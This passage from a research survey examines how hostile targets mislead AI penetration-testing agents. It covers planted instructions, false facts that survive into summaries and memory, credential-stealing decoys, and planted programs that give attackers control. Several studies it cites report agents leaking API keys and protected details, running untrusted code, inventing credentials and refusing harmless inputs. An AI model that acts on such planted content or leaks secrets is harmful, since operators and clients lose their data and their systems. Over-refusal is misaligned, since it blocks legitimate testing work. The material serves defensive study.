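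Vervier argues that testing agents are especially easy to mislead because their developers make them proactive, nosy and aggressive. Those traits are useful in a tester, so suppressing them has drawbacks. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4o a system prompt that described their traps and told it to avoid them. The traps' success rate fell from 84% to 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of the harmless inputs, too many for it to do its job.

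### Planted instructions and planted false facts

Suppose an ideal agent chose each action in two steps:

b = B(o)

a = C(g, b)

A reconnaissance agent first uses tool output to form beliefs about the target, then chooses an action based on its goal and those beliefs. A planted instruction succeeds when text from the target enters the second step directly and the agent treats it as part of its goal. A planted false fact corrupts the agent's beliefs without changing how it chooses actions from them. Perfectly separating instructions from data would stop the planted instruction, but the agent would still believe a false version number, because its operator wants it to use version numbers.

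Vervier says planting false facts is not prompt injection. In his attack with the fake sign-in service, the agent does what its operator asked, but in an environment that an outsider has falsified. The outsider never addresses the agent or tries to override its instructions. Vervier accepts that indirect prompt injection is the closest earlier work, but says his attack involves "no prompt manipulation at all".

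A filter that looks for commands can miss false facts. Of the 15 techniques that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues devised, 11 rely on misinformation and only one requires prompt injection.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue for treating both as one problem. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges whether sharing information is appropriate by its circumstances, including who sends it, who receives it and under what authority. In their view, many attacks supply a false fact that would make the requested action appropriate if it were true. Text that imitates a system message makes a false claim about the sender, and an order to ignore earlier instructions makes a false claim to authority. A scanned page might falsely state that the client has added another server to the test. Although this is worded as a fact rather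 than an order, an agent that accepts it will attack a machine it has no permission to touch.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the effect of false claims of permission with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The two emails in a pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had permission to reply or made a neutral request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector of prompt injection, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then gave the emails to Llama-3.3-70B with a user request that allowed it only to read them. It replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission and 50% of the neutral ones. The false claim added little, and most of the failure came from the model misjudging what its user had allowed. The version with SecAlign training did worse, replying to 88% of the emails that claimed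 permission and 85% of the neutral ones.

They also argue that no fixed rule can solve the problem. A rule that rejects every unverified claim will reject some true ones, and a rule that accepts unverified claims will let some attacks through.

Planted instructions and false facts both work because the agent acts on claims it hasn't verified, but they need different remedies. Separating instructions from data addresses only planted instructions, while false facts need to be checked against other evidence. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes structural traps that need neither and lead an agent in circles whether or not it believes anything false. The few agents that resisted false content still fell into these traps at high rates.

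Many payloads combine the two types. Mantis sends an agent a false message that it has nearly succeeded, followed by instructions on what to run. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues got agents to run untrusted code on their own machines using messages that never addressed the agents and only described running the code as useful for an attack. Such a message could be classed as a false fact or a disguised instruction, depending on the definition.

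### Which weaknesses may have aged?

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues list seven weaknesses in agents based on language models. They argue that all seven result from how developers design and train these models, so later models will probably share them. The four models in their main tests, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, date from 2024. The assessments in the last column are inferences.

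| Weakness | How a target can use it | Has it aged? |
|---|---|---|
| Training bias | Plant signs of famous flaws, which models tend to pursue | Probably not, though the favoured flaws will change |
| Reliance on untrusted input | Plant false versions, logs or notices | No, because the agent has to use what it finds |
| Limited memory and context | Bury a good lead among useless ones | Probably, in part |
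| Search behaviour | Draw the agent down one long path | Probably, in part |
| Hallucination | Promise missing credentials until the agent invents some | Probably less frequent now |
| Special characters | Use characters that the model misreads | Varies by model |
| Alignment constraints | Plant text that makes the model refuse to continue | No, but the text that triggers a refusal will change |

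The evidence on memory comes from PentestGPT, which keeps a written list of possible tasks. The researchers gave it a list with one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials, and then added irrelevant ones. The agent chose the valuable task in 100% of runs at first, but in only about 20% once the list had grown to about 60 tasks, or 10,000 tokens. Newer models handle long inputs better, so that figure is a poor guide to current agents, but choosing among many plausible leads is still a problem.

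To test search behaviour, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT a file server where one folder had a promising name and contained 250 nested folders. In 20 trials, the agent consistently followed them to the bottom. They expected even reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to do the same because such models don't revisit earlier steps. That premise now looks weak, since Ye and colleagues describe a reasoning model's intermediate text as exploration, in which the model can try dead ends and backtrack.

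The special characters are the most model-specific. Short runs of rare tokens made Llama 3.1 produce nonsense, but each model's vocabulary and training text determine which tokens are rare.

Reliance on untrusted input is the weakness least likely to disappear. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues attribute it to the lack of any internal way to verify claims. An agent can partly compensate by using a second tool, for example to test how a service behaves instead of accepting the version number in its banner, but the same hostile target supplies both results.

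## How does one poisoned result affect later tool calls?

An agent can read a payload in a banner early in a scan and act on it much later, because the banner stays in the context until the harness removes it. By then, the agent may have copied the banner's content into its notes.

### From tool output to report

A long scan produces more text than a model can usefully read at once, so many harnesses replace older results with notes or a summary. The loop then has two parts:

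wₜ = U(wₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = M(g, wₜ)

Here w is the agent's written notes and U is the step that updates them. As before, o is tool output, g is the goal, M is the model and a is an action. The target's text, r, is part of o, so it can now affect later actions only through w. But the agent may write a claim from r into w without noting that it came from the target.

The agent uses its notes to plan its next tool call. *SPA* (2026), which concerns agents that keep information between requests, distinguishes between injections that change the control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order, and those that change the data flow, meaning the values the agent passes to them. A false version number can change a recon agent's control flow by making it try the wrong exploit. A planted hostname changes the data flow if the agent uses it as the target of its next scan.

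Tool-call arguments can also leak information. Dong and colleagues gave five model configurations a routine task, an invented customer profile and an untrusted note claiming that the tool call had to include protected details from the profile. Depending on the model, between 20.8% and 75.0% of sessions produced a call containing such details. When a policy explicitly restricted the use of these details, the models violated it in 40 of 90 sessions. The calls were otherwise valid, so a check on which tools the agent may use would have allowed them. The researchers recorded the arguments without sending them anywhere, so the experiment measured attempted disclosures.

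### The decommissioned service

Suppose a client orders a test of one server. The port scan finds remote login, a website and an administration panel on port 8443. An intruder already controls the server and wants to keep the panel out of the test report, so they add a line to the remote-login banner falsely stating that the panel on port 8443 has been decommissioned. The line contains no instruction and doesn't mention AI.

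| Step | What the agent does | What remains of the claim's origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool output | Reads the banner | The harness labels the text as output from the remote-login port |
| 2. Notes | Writes "Port 8443: admin panel, decommissioned" | Nothing |
| 3. Plan and next call | Drops port 8443 from its list and scans the website | Nothing, and the omission looks like the agent's own decision |
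| 4. Report | Writes that it found no vulnerabilities on the host | Nothing, and the claim itself has disappeared |

At step 2, the agent fails to record where the claim came from. If it had written "the remote-login banner describes the panel as decommissioned; not checked", the model at step 3 could have seen that the target made the claim. It could also have noticed that the port scan showed the port open, and one request to the panel would probably have shown whether the claim was true. By step 4, the client has nothing to question, because although a client can test a false finding, a skipped service may leave no trace in the report.

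The example is invented, but *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a close parallel. A simple coding assistant read a false claim in a web source that its project had moved to a different database. The version that stored and retrieved whatever it read adopted the error every time, while a version that limited how far a low-trust source could change its beliefs never did.

However, the second version failed every time when the same statement arrived through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. A port scanner is this kind of tool, because the program is trustworthy but the banner it copies may not be. The second version resisted again only when the memory system kept the original source's low rating with the claim. This protection also made the assistant reject a true correction from a low-trust source.

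### How a summary hides the source

A summary can remove a payload, which ends its influence unless the agent rereads the original output. It can also remove the suspicious wording but keep the claim or the suggested action. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies the second case. Provenance is the record of where information came from. In the paper's example, a web page suggests resuming a particular workflow, and the model that writes the agent's memory records it as the user's own workflow.

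They propose a rule that such a memory breaks. In simplified form:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(sources of the claim)

A summary may repeat a claim, but it shouldn't give the claim more authority than its least trusted source has. The note in the decommissioned-service example breaks this rule by presenting a target's statement as a finding.

Xu and colleagues had six open models write memories in scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. Between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as user history, an established workflow or something similar, even with models whose memories seldom led to the attacker's action. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and their prompt asked for helpful memories without asking them to track how trustworthy each source was. The result therefore applies to memory that isn't designed to preserve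 sources, and stronger models with better prompts may preserve sources more often.

Inspecting the finished note can't reliably recover where a claim came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a later component may be unable to tell whether a claim is data from the environment, a user's preference, a model's inference or an authorised policy. For example, the word "decommissioned" in a recon agent's notes could be the target's claim, the client's instruction or the agent's own conclusion.

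The harness's code can matter more here than the model. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested how nine coding harnesses summarise a long conversation to free up space. Five first turned the conversation into a single block of plain text, which removed any reliable record of who had written each message. In these harnesses, a planted approval appeared in the summary as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of runs. The other four kept each message's role in a separate field, and the approval never appeared as the user's instruction, though it often survived in the summary as text from a document.

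Dabirsiaghi also tested what a new agent does with such a summary. When the summary contained a planted rule that one folder was off limits, the agent's plan avoided the folder in 92% of runs, compared with 98% when the user had given the rule and 6% when there was no rule. This is the closest published result to an agent skipping port 8443, although the planted text was a rule rather than a factual claim. Summarising the conversation five times in a row neither strengthened the planted text nor removed it.

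A claim that reaches the summary doesn't always lead to action. Agents acted on a planted approval for a risky command less often in long sessions than in short ones. They were equally reluctant when the approval was genuine, which suggests they were wary of the command and had not detected the deception. In a live test, the agent's doubts about the planted material sometimes entered the summary too, and this stopped the attack about half the time.

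### One model or several

In a single-model design, the model that reads the tool output also chooses the next action. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe the alternative used by PentestGPT, PenHeal and AutoAttacker. A summariser condenses the tool output, a reasoner adds the result to a shared store of findings and picks the next step, and an executor writes the command. All three roles usually run on the same model, with different prompts and separate contexts, so the reasoner tends to share the summariser's weaknesses. It also has less evidence because it works from the summary.

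This division probably helps against crude instructions. A summariser that lists only ports and software versions will tend to drop an order to run a command, and it can't carry out the order if it has no tools. False facts are more likely to get through, because the summariser's task is to keep facts. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that PentestGPT stored potential leads without assessing whether they were genuine. They counted a false fact as a success once PentestGPT stored it, so their success rates for misinformation don't show how often false facts changed later commands.

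A later module may miss a poisoned result because it checks for different errors. *APT-Agent* has separate modules for choosing tactics, writing commands and translating tool output. Another compares commands with a database from Metasploit, a widely used exploitation toolkit, and corrects any the model has invented. A valid command should pass this check even if it is based on a false note.

A planner can catch steps that don't fit the task. In *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), Browser-use, a web agent without a separate planning layer, acted on crude false memories. Agent-E, which has a planner and an executor, usually rejected planted steps that clearly departed from the user's request, but it accepted steps written to fit the task. A claim about which services are still running fits a reconnaissance task well. The paper's attacks altered the agents' memory or plans directly, whereas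 a hostile target must first get its text through the tools and the summariser.

If the planner accepts a false claim, the damage can spread to every task it assigns. *PEAR* (2025) injected instructions into the messages between planners and executors. In harmful tasks with GPT models, attacks succeeded 82% of the time at the start of the planner's work and 61% at the start of the executor's. With Gemini models, the gap was much smaller, at 89% and 85%.

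Splitting the work among agents isn't necessary to perform well on simpler tests. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* compared 13 penetration-testing frameworks, and single-agent designs took half of the top six places on the easier tasks. The paper also shows that wrong material in a store can mislead an agent even when no attacker put it there. Three of six frameworks scored higher without their libraries of outside knowledge, mainly because the material they had retrieved didn't match the target. One framework's score rose from 42 to 57.

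None of these experiments compared the same recon agent with and without the split on the same poisoned scans, so they don't establish which design is safer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested one single-model agent, HackingBuddy. With GPT-4o, most traps failed, but only because the agent ran the same standard command regardless of what it had read, and it made no meaningful progress.

### What the agent can do limits the harm

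The same false belief can lead to a poor report or a compromised computer, depending on the agent's tools, network access and credentials.

| Outcome | What the agent must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or false findings | Write a report | It omits a working administration panel or reports a flaw in a decoy |
| Wasted effort | Make further tool calls | It repeats failed tests or follows useless leads |
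| Requests outside the agreed scope | Choose which addresses to contact | It scans another company's server because a page lists it as part of the test |
| Disclosed credentials | Read secrets and send text out | It submits a key or password to the target |
| Requests to internal systems | Reach a private network | It opens an internal service that outsiders can't reach |
| Commands on the tester's machine | Run a shell or other code | It runs a program that the target supplied |

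One payload can cause several of these outcomes. The first two need no special privileges, and *ATOBench* measures both. It used a proxy between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable web shop to change selected replies before the agent saw them. All five models were told to treat the target's replies as untrusted evidence. When the proxy made successful SQL injection attempts look like failures, the share of runs in which the agent proved and reported the flaw fell from 44% to zero.

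In the deceptive runs, the agents took a median of 14 more actions than in matching runs with honest replies, but got no closer to the answer. In 19 of the 75 runs, they tried an alternative approach the researchers had defined in advance. None of these attempts produced proof, although a working route remained. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs didn't restore the finding either.

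Agents coped better with two other deceptions, which changed only the first one or two relevant replies. The share of proved and reported findings fell from 45.3% to 40.0% in one case and from 84.0% to 58.7% in the other. The false banner about port 8443 is more like these deceptions than like the SQL injection case, because a direct request to the panel would contradict it. But the agent has to make that request, which is unnecessary according to its notes.

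A poisoned result can keep wasting an agent's effort after the agent has left the original lead. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues lured PentestGPT into listing every writable file on a system. More than 2,000 names stayed in its history, and each later step took about 60 times as long. In another test, three files that supposedly led to credentials sent the agent in a circle. PentestGPT began to invent hidden files after three rounds and credentials after eight, so an agent can also produce false findings that did not come from the target.

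Agents are also poorly equipped to recognise decoys before reporting them. *Rouxii* (2026) found no explicit mechanism in the offensive-agent frameworks it examined for telling real services from decoys.

The more serious outcomes depend on what the scanner can access. PortSwigger warns that an AI-powered scanner logged in to a site might delete users or change account settings. It also describes a two-stage leak, in which the scanner first reads a secret during ordinary testing, for instance on an administrator's configuration page, then later reads a planted product review and posts the secret in a public form. The attack needs the content of both pages, which the agent holds in its context.

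Researchers have demonstrated command execution on testers' machines and credential capture. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) captured credentials with a decoy that requested agents' API keys.

### Many hosts, small chances

A network test can cover hundreds of machines. If each of n hostile hosts has the same independent chance p of steering the agent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

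P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each hostile host succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n hosts fail is (1 − p)^n. With p = 2% and n = 100, that chance is about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. Reducing p to 0.2% lowers the chance of at least one success to about 18%, but it rises to about 86% if the agent meets 1,000 hostile hosts. These values are illustrative, and n counts only hostile hosts whose payload the agent reads.

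Ayzenshteyn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent that fell for 14.19% of their traps despite several combined protections. After ten traps, the chance that at least one works is 78.35%.

The formula assumes that results on different hosts are independent. That may be wrong if every host carries the same payload and the same model reads it, because the model may react the same way each time. In the extreme case, the injection succeeds on all 100 hosts or on none, and the chance of at least one success stays at 2%. The expected number of successes is np = 2 in both cases, but a typical run has about two successes if the hosts are independent, whereas identical reactions give a 2% chance of 100 successes and none otherwise.

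Earlier hosts can also change p for later ones. A false claim in the notes may make a similar claim on the next host more believable, while an agent that recognises one trap may become more careful. Starting each host with a fresh context prevents this, but the model still has the same weaknesses on every host.

An average success rate can hide large differences between agents. Wang and colleagues captured API keys in 18.8% of runs, which by the formula gives a risk of about 65% over five encounters. But all the disclosures came from two of the eight agents. Those two disclosed a key in 9 of 12 runs, a rate that makes disclosure almost certain within five encounters. The other six disclosed none in 36 runs. If these rates held, an operator who picked one of the eight agents at random would face a risk of about 25%, not 65%. With only six runs per agent, though, the true rate for the other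 six may be above zero.

### Persistence in memory, shared notes and other agents

If an agent keeps memory between sessions, a poisoned result can affect a later test of a different system. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of carryover with 288 cases in office and project work. In one, an imported note gave the wrong recipient for expense payments. After the researchers removed the note and began a new session, the agent still named the wrong recipient in an otherwise normal summary.

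In trials where an injected rule from outside content had already entered the agent's memory, the rule changed the later decision 59.38% to 76.39% of the time across four combinations of agent and model. On average, in 55.71% of these trials the agent made the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour. The first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made storage more likely than it would be in an ordinary scan.

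Harmless work after a rule is stored doesn't necessarily weaken it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested agents after up to five unrelated, harmless interactions. Attack success rates fell in some settings but stayed high in several others, with no general decline. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) covers more than stored rules. Its 486 test cases include false facts and changes to what the agent may act on. The decommissioned-service note is a false fact. If it stays in memory, the agent may skip the panel again in next year's test, even if the server's owner has replaced the banner.

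Other agents can pick up the error from shared notes. If one agent scans and another plans, the planner may never see the banner itself. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies spread between agents that have no shared memory and don't message each other directly. The payload travels through material that users ask their agents to read and write during ordinary work. A security team's findings document or ticket system could spread a payload in the same way.

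*Mind Viruses* (2026) found that payloads spreading between agents died out unless they clearly told each agent to pass them on, and that stronger Claude models tended to treat such self-spreading ideas as harmful. A false scan result may spread without such an instruction, because reconnaissance agents share findings as part of their job. This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have followed a false banner through a team of recon agents.

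Once a claim has spread, removing it from the target isn't enough. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that messages between agents carry their sender, the evidence they cite and whether anyone has verified it. A harness could use these records to find the contaminated source, remove values derived from it and keep them out of memory.

Logs can help reconstruct a missing origin afterwards. *AgentTracer* (2026) traces decisions back through an agent's recorded reasoning and tool calls, and located the injection point with more than 85% accuracy in 45 cross-session cases. It works less well when the log contains tool calls but no reasoning. For the decommissioned service, an investigator would also need a reason to check the logs, and wouldn't get one from a report that finds the host clean.

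## What happened when researchers turned targets against testing agents?

In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning used a hostile web server to attack Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework for agents that find and exploit security flaws. One of their 14 payload variants was a disguised security notice, which the agent mistook for a real finding. In 2026, other researchers attacked more agents, naming the models and using different kinds of payload.

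### The CAI experiment

The target was a small Python web server on the researchers' own network. Each variant was a page with text meant to make the agent run something for the attacker, usually a command that would give the attacker control of the agent's machine. The researchers told CAI to analyse the server and checked by hand whether the attack had worked. They ran each variant ten times, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91.4%).

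| What the payload relied on | Variants | Successful attempts | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to run a command | 2 | 20 of 20 (100%) | Under 10 seconds |
| Encoded text | 4 | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | Under 20 seconds |
| Indirect references in a command | 2 | 19 of 20 (95%) | Under 18 seconds |
| A script that the agent saves first | 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | Under 30 seconds |
| Look-alike characters | 2 | 17 of 20 (85%) | Under 25 seconds |
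| The agent's use of Python | 1 | 8 of 10 (80%) | Under 22 seconds |
| Comments and documentation | 1 | 7 of 10 (70%) | Under 15 seconds |

The mean time to compromise was about 20 seconds. In one variant, the agent sent the server its environment variables (the settings a shell passes to the programs it starts), including an API key. In another, the agent wrote the attack program itself, so the attack depended on the model's coding ability.

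Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning also report a success rate of 100%. This figure counts variants instead of attempts, and means that each of the 14 worked at least once. On its own, that is a weak test. A variant that works only 20% of the time still has a good chance of working at least once in ten attempts:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

No category had more than three failures, so every variant must have worked at least seven times out of ten. But ten attempts are too few to rank the categories with confidence, because seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

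The researchers don't name the language model that ran the agent. CAI can use models from several developers, so readers can't repeat the test exactly or tell how much of the 91.4% was due to the model rather than the harness. The agent also had instructions to exploit flaws automatically where possible, and a more cautious configuration might have behaved differently.

It is also unclear how well protected the agent was. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning call the attacked systems "unprotected", but they write that every attack variant initially worked even though guardrails were already active. After they built new guardrails, none of 140 attempts succeeded.

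Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI. Rynning, of Oracle, discovered and reported the flaw. Alias Robotics had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, but more reason to present the fix favourably.

The researchers conclude that current security agents based on language models are fundamentally unsafe in hostile environments without comprehensive defences. Their experiment covered only one framework, CAI, and tested payloads only in page bodies, since the agent's first request, for headers, returned ordinary headers. It can't show how CAI would react to a payload in a banner or a certificate, or how other agents would react to the same pages.

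The success rate is also only one part of the risk an operator faces. For a single test, the chance of harm is roughly:

P(harm) = P(hostile) × P(read | hostile) × P(act | read) × P(damage | act)

The four terms are the chances that the target contains a payload, the agent reads it, the agent then does what the attacker wants, and the action causes damage. The CAI experiment estimates the third term, P(act | read). The researchers made the first two close to 1 by pointing the agent at a site with a payload on its main page. If one real test in a thousand involved such a payload, and the agent always read it, a 91.4% success rate would mean one successful attack in about 1,100 tests. The true share of hostile targets is unknown, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure it.

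### Later flaws in CAI

CAI remained vulnerable to hostile targets even with its new guardrails. In an advisory on GitHub (2025), the researcher Edoardo Ottavianelli described a target that exposed fake SSH login details. The agent collected them and passed them to its own login tool, and text inside them then ran as a command on the machine hosting CAI.

Security engineers call this command injection, a kind of bug that was familiar long before language models. The model behaved normally, because testers are supposed to try any credentials they find. The payload was false data, with no request to the model.

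Another GitHub advisory, from January 2026, does involve prompt injection. Instructions in a web page's comments could lead the agent to misuse a file-search tool that CAI let it call without a person's approval. CAI passed the tool's arguments to a shell without checking them, so the tool could run other commands.

Developers can fix both flaws by checking the tools' inputs, without changing the model. The advisories describe possible attacks but give no success rates. They show that P(damage | act) depends partly on ordinary programming errors, because a small mistake by the model can lead to a serious compromise if the harness handles its output unsafely.

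### Giving credentials to the wrong party

Vervier presented the attack with the fake sign-in service at TROOPERS, a security conference, in June 2026. The attack is meant to collect the test credentials that an operator gives an agent for pages behind a login. In the scenario on the slides, a company keeps its main application's code in a public repository and has an agent test the staging site, a private copy of the application, before every release. An outsider posts a comment in the repository that mentions a sign-in service the outsider runs. The agent finds the comment during reconnaissance, decides to test the service and logs in, and the outsider records whatever the agent submits.

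The TROOPERS conference page for the talk *Counteroffensive AI* (2026) outlines a live demonstration with one web application, one agent and a fake sign-in service. The agent is planned to give up a password, then a client secret, which identifies an application to the sign-in service, and finally a one-time code.

The talk was also to include a simpler example, in which an agent on a practice network finds a file containing a password hint and tries the password everywhere. This is good testing if the target isn't hostile, but on a hostile target the outcome depends on who put the file there, which the agent can't tell from the file.

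The slides don't give a success rate, the name of the product or model, or the number of times Vervier ran the attack. A working demonstration shows that the attack can work against at least one agent, but not how often it would work against others.

TROOPERS also describes a larger version, in which an attacker plants references on 10,000 sites once and collects credentials for months as companies test those sites. It argues from costs and gives no figures for how many of the sites an agent would visit or how many agents would follow the reference. The harm also depends on the account. A temporary login for a staging site is worth little to an outsider, but an administrator's login that also works on the live site could be worth a great deal.

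Wang and colleagues measured a related kind of disclosure with their decoy that requested API keys. These keys give access to a paid model, so the agent's operator bears the loss.

The researchers compared three versions of the decoy, with 48 runs each. A decoy that always gave the same reply obtained no keys. One that asked for the key after three exchanges obtained five, and one that adapted to the agent's behaviour obtained nine. Tests that use only a fixed payload may therefore understate what a target can obtain over several exchanges.

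The two agents that disclosed keys were CAI and PentestAgent, both open-source agents running on DeepSeek V4. The smaller Flash version of the model disclosed the key in all six of its runs, and the larger Pro version did so in three of six. CAI instructed the model to inspect replies for malicious content, but the model still submitted the key when the request looked like part of an exploit.

Three agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed nothing, and Wang and colleagues report that the models recognised an attempt to steal credentials. But none of the eight agents ran on both Claude and DeepSeek, so the experiment can't fully separate the model's effect from the harness's. Strix, an agent that used DeepSeek, also disclosed nothing, because it ran its tools in a container without access to the key. Two other agents on DeepSeek didn't disclose their keys either, and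 Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

### A scanner inside the company network

PortSwigger describes how an outsider could exploit a scanner's position on a company's internal network. Instructions planted in a comment or review make the scanner send a request to an internal service, such as an administration page, that the outsider can't reach directly. The scanner then posts the reply where the outsider can read it.

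Attackers have long made other machines send requests for them. When the machine is a server, this is called server-side request forgery, and it normally requires a flaw in the server's code. Here, the scanner already chooses which requests to send, so the attacker only has to influence what it chooses. PortSwigger adds that flaws in how a site routes traffic can extend the attack to more internal machines, even if the company has restricted the scanner's most dangerous functions.

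PortSwigger compares the attack to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Here the scanner takes the place of the browser, and the scanner's network position and accounts take the place of the visitor's session.

The comparison understates the danger in one respect. Browsers normally prevent the malicious page from reading the other site's reply, so the attacker can trigger an action but can't see the result. A scanner reads every reply by design, and can use what it learns in its next request or pass it on.

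PortSwigger wrote the scenario as teaching material and gives no measurements of how often scanners comply. The parts that don't involve the model are well established, since an internal machine can reach internal services. The uncertain part is again P(act | read), the probability that the model acts on an injected instruction it has read, which will vary between scanners and models.

### Tests on other agents and current models

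No one appears to have retested the 14 CAI variants on a named current model. They would probably work less often now. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind automated attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist prompt injection. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) calls the explicit injections used in Mantis, Pasquini's earlier system, "mostly ineffective" against modern models and defences.

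Pasquini and colleagues therefore tried an attack with no planted instructions. Their decoy systems contained a program that seemed necessary for an agent to continue its test. The program worked as documented, but running it also let the attacker run code on the agent's machine.

The researchers examined 12 open-source testing agents, including CAI, PentestGPT and Strix, and recreated ten of them in a shared testbed, using each agent's own system prompt and main tools. They ran each recreated agent once with every combination of six models and three decoys, for 180 runs in total. Each run lasted up to 70 turns, and an attack counted as successful only if the planted program left a marker file on the agent's machine. This is a clearer criterion than the manual checks in the CAI study.

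| Model | Runs in which the planted program ran |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 of 30 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30 of 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 of 30 |

The attack succeeded in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%). In the other four, the model refused to start the penetration test. Every agent that began the test found, inspected and ran the program, even though the researchers had told the agents that the environment was untrusted. The 97.8% rate covers both P(read | hostile) and P(act | read), because the agents had to find the program themselves.

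Claude Opus 4.8 was tested in both this experiment and the one by Wang and colleagues. It refused to hand over an API key in one but ran the planted program every time in the other. A request for a secret looks suspicious in any context, whereas running an unfamiliar program can be a sensible step in a security test. A model's resistance to one kind of deception therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

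The 97.8% figure applies to carefully built programs on systems designed around them. Pasquini and colleagues report that agents often spotted programs with familiar signs of malware, but they don't say how often. Each decoy made the planted program the obvious way forward, while a real network offers many other leads. The shared testbed may hide differences between the original harnesses, and one run per combination is weak evidence about any particular pairing of agent and model. All the authors work at Cracken, which sells its own security-testing product.

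Their review of the agents' code and configuration addresses P(damage | act), which the CAI experiment did not. An attacker who could run code where the agent ran its tools could read secrets in 11 of the 12 agents. The exception was Strix, which also protected its secrets in the test by Wang and colleagues. In ten agents, the attacker could keep access after the operator reset the tool environment, and in ten, the attacker could gain some form of access to the operator's own machine. Three agents had no sandbox, so the planted program would run directly on that machine.

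Pasquini and colleagues assumed that every optional guardrail was switched on, including CAI's protection against prompt injection. That protection did not prevent the compromise, because the attack contained no injected instructions for it to detect.

These agents are all open source. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a similar attack on two widely used commercial tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, though they were reviewing source code rather than doing network reconnaissance. The researchers added a harmful program to a copy of an open-source library, along with documentation that presented the program as a security check. When they asked the tools to test the library's security, both ran the program.

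The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers had designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't need to change it for the others. The agents ran with settings in which an automatic classifier, instead of a person, approves risky commands. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files weren't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway.

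The AI Now Institute repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but doesn't report a success rate. It uses the result to argue against government initiatives to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence. It calls the attack prompt injection, although the planted documentation only recommends a tool to the library's contributors, much as real documentation does.

Published attacks on network-testing agents cover almost no commercial products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives buyers some reason to doubt that stricter development makes these products safer. In 2025, the researchers' team at IBM tested two proprietary agent systems, neither of them a security tester. One helped developers fix reported bugs, and anyone who could file a bug report could write text for it to read.

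Instructions in a bug report led the assistant to run commands on the machine that hosted it. From there, the team reached internal storage containing copies of code from other projects that used the assistant. The developers had limited the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of those could start other programs.

The assistant also accepted false claims. When an error message in a bug report didn't match the code it supposedly came from, the assistant often relied on the report, even though it could check the code. A recon agent faces a similar choice when a banner describes a service as decommissioned but the port scan shows it open.

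## Can defenders use it against hostile agents?

A company can plant text on its server for a criminal's recon agent to read during a scan. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a new line of defensive research that uses such text to disrupt an attacking agent's decisions.

*Say Shibboleth* dates the idea to late 2024, when three teams published versions of it. Reworr and Volkov built a honeypot that made attacking agents reveal themselves. Heckel and Weller used planted text to disrupt agents' work. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built Mantis, which sabotages the agent and can take over the machine it runs on.

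### Mantis

Pasquini and colleagues designed Mantis for an owner who doesn't know a machine's flaws and so can't fix them before an attack. Mantis runs a decoy alongside the real services. In the main experiments, the decoy was either a file server that accepted anonymous logins or a website with a login page vulnerable to SQL injection. Apart from a lure in the website's header, Mantis plants nothing until an agent exploits the decoy. It then adds the payload to the decoy's next reply.

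The delay is partly a check on intent. An ordinary visitor has no reason to break into a login page, so Pasquini and colleagues treat anyone who does as malicious.

In one of its two modes, Mantis stalls the agent. The payload directs it to a fake file server, with a message that the data it needs is somewhere inside. Each time the agent opens a folder, Mantis creates more folders below it and repeats the message. None of the agents tried to leave. Long folder listings also raise the attacker's costs, because model providers charge by the amount of text. The increase was largest for an agent that fed its recent results back to the model at every step, and small for one that cut off long inputs.

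In the counterattack mode, the payload gets the agent to run a program that gives the defender remote control of the agent's machine. The defender could then collect information about the attacker or shut the attack down.

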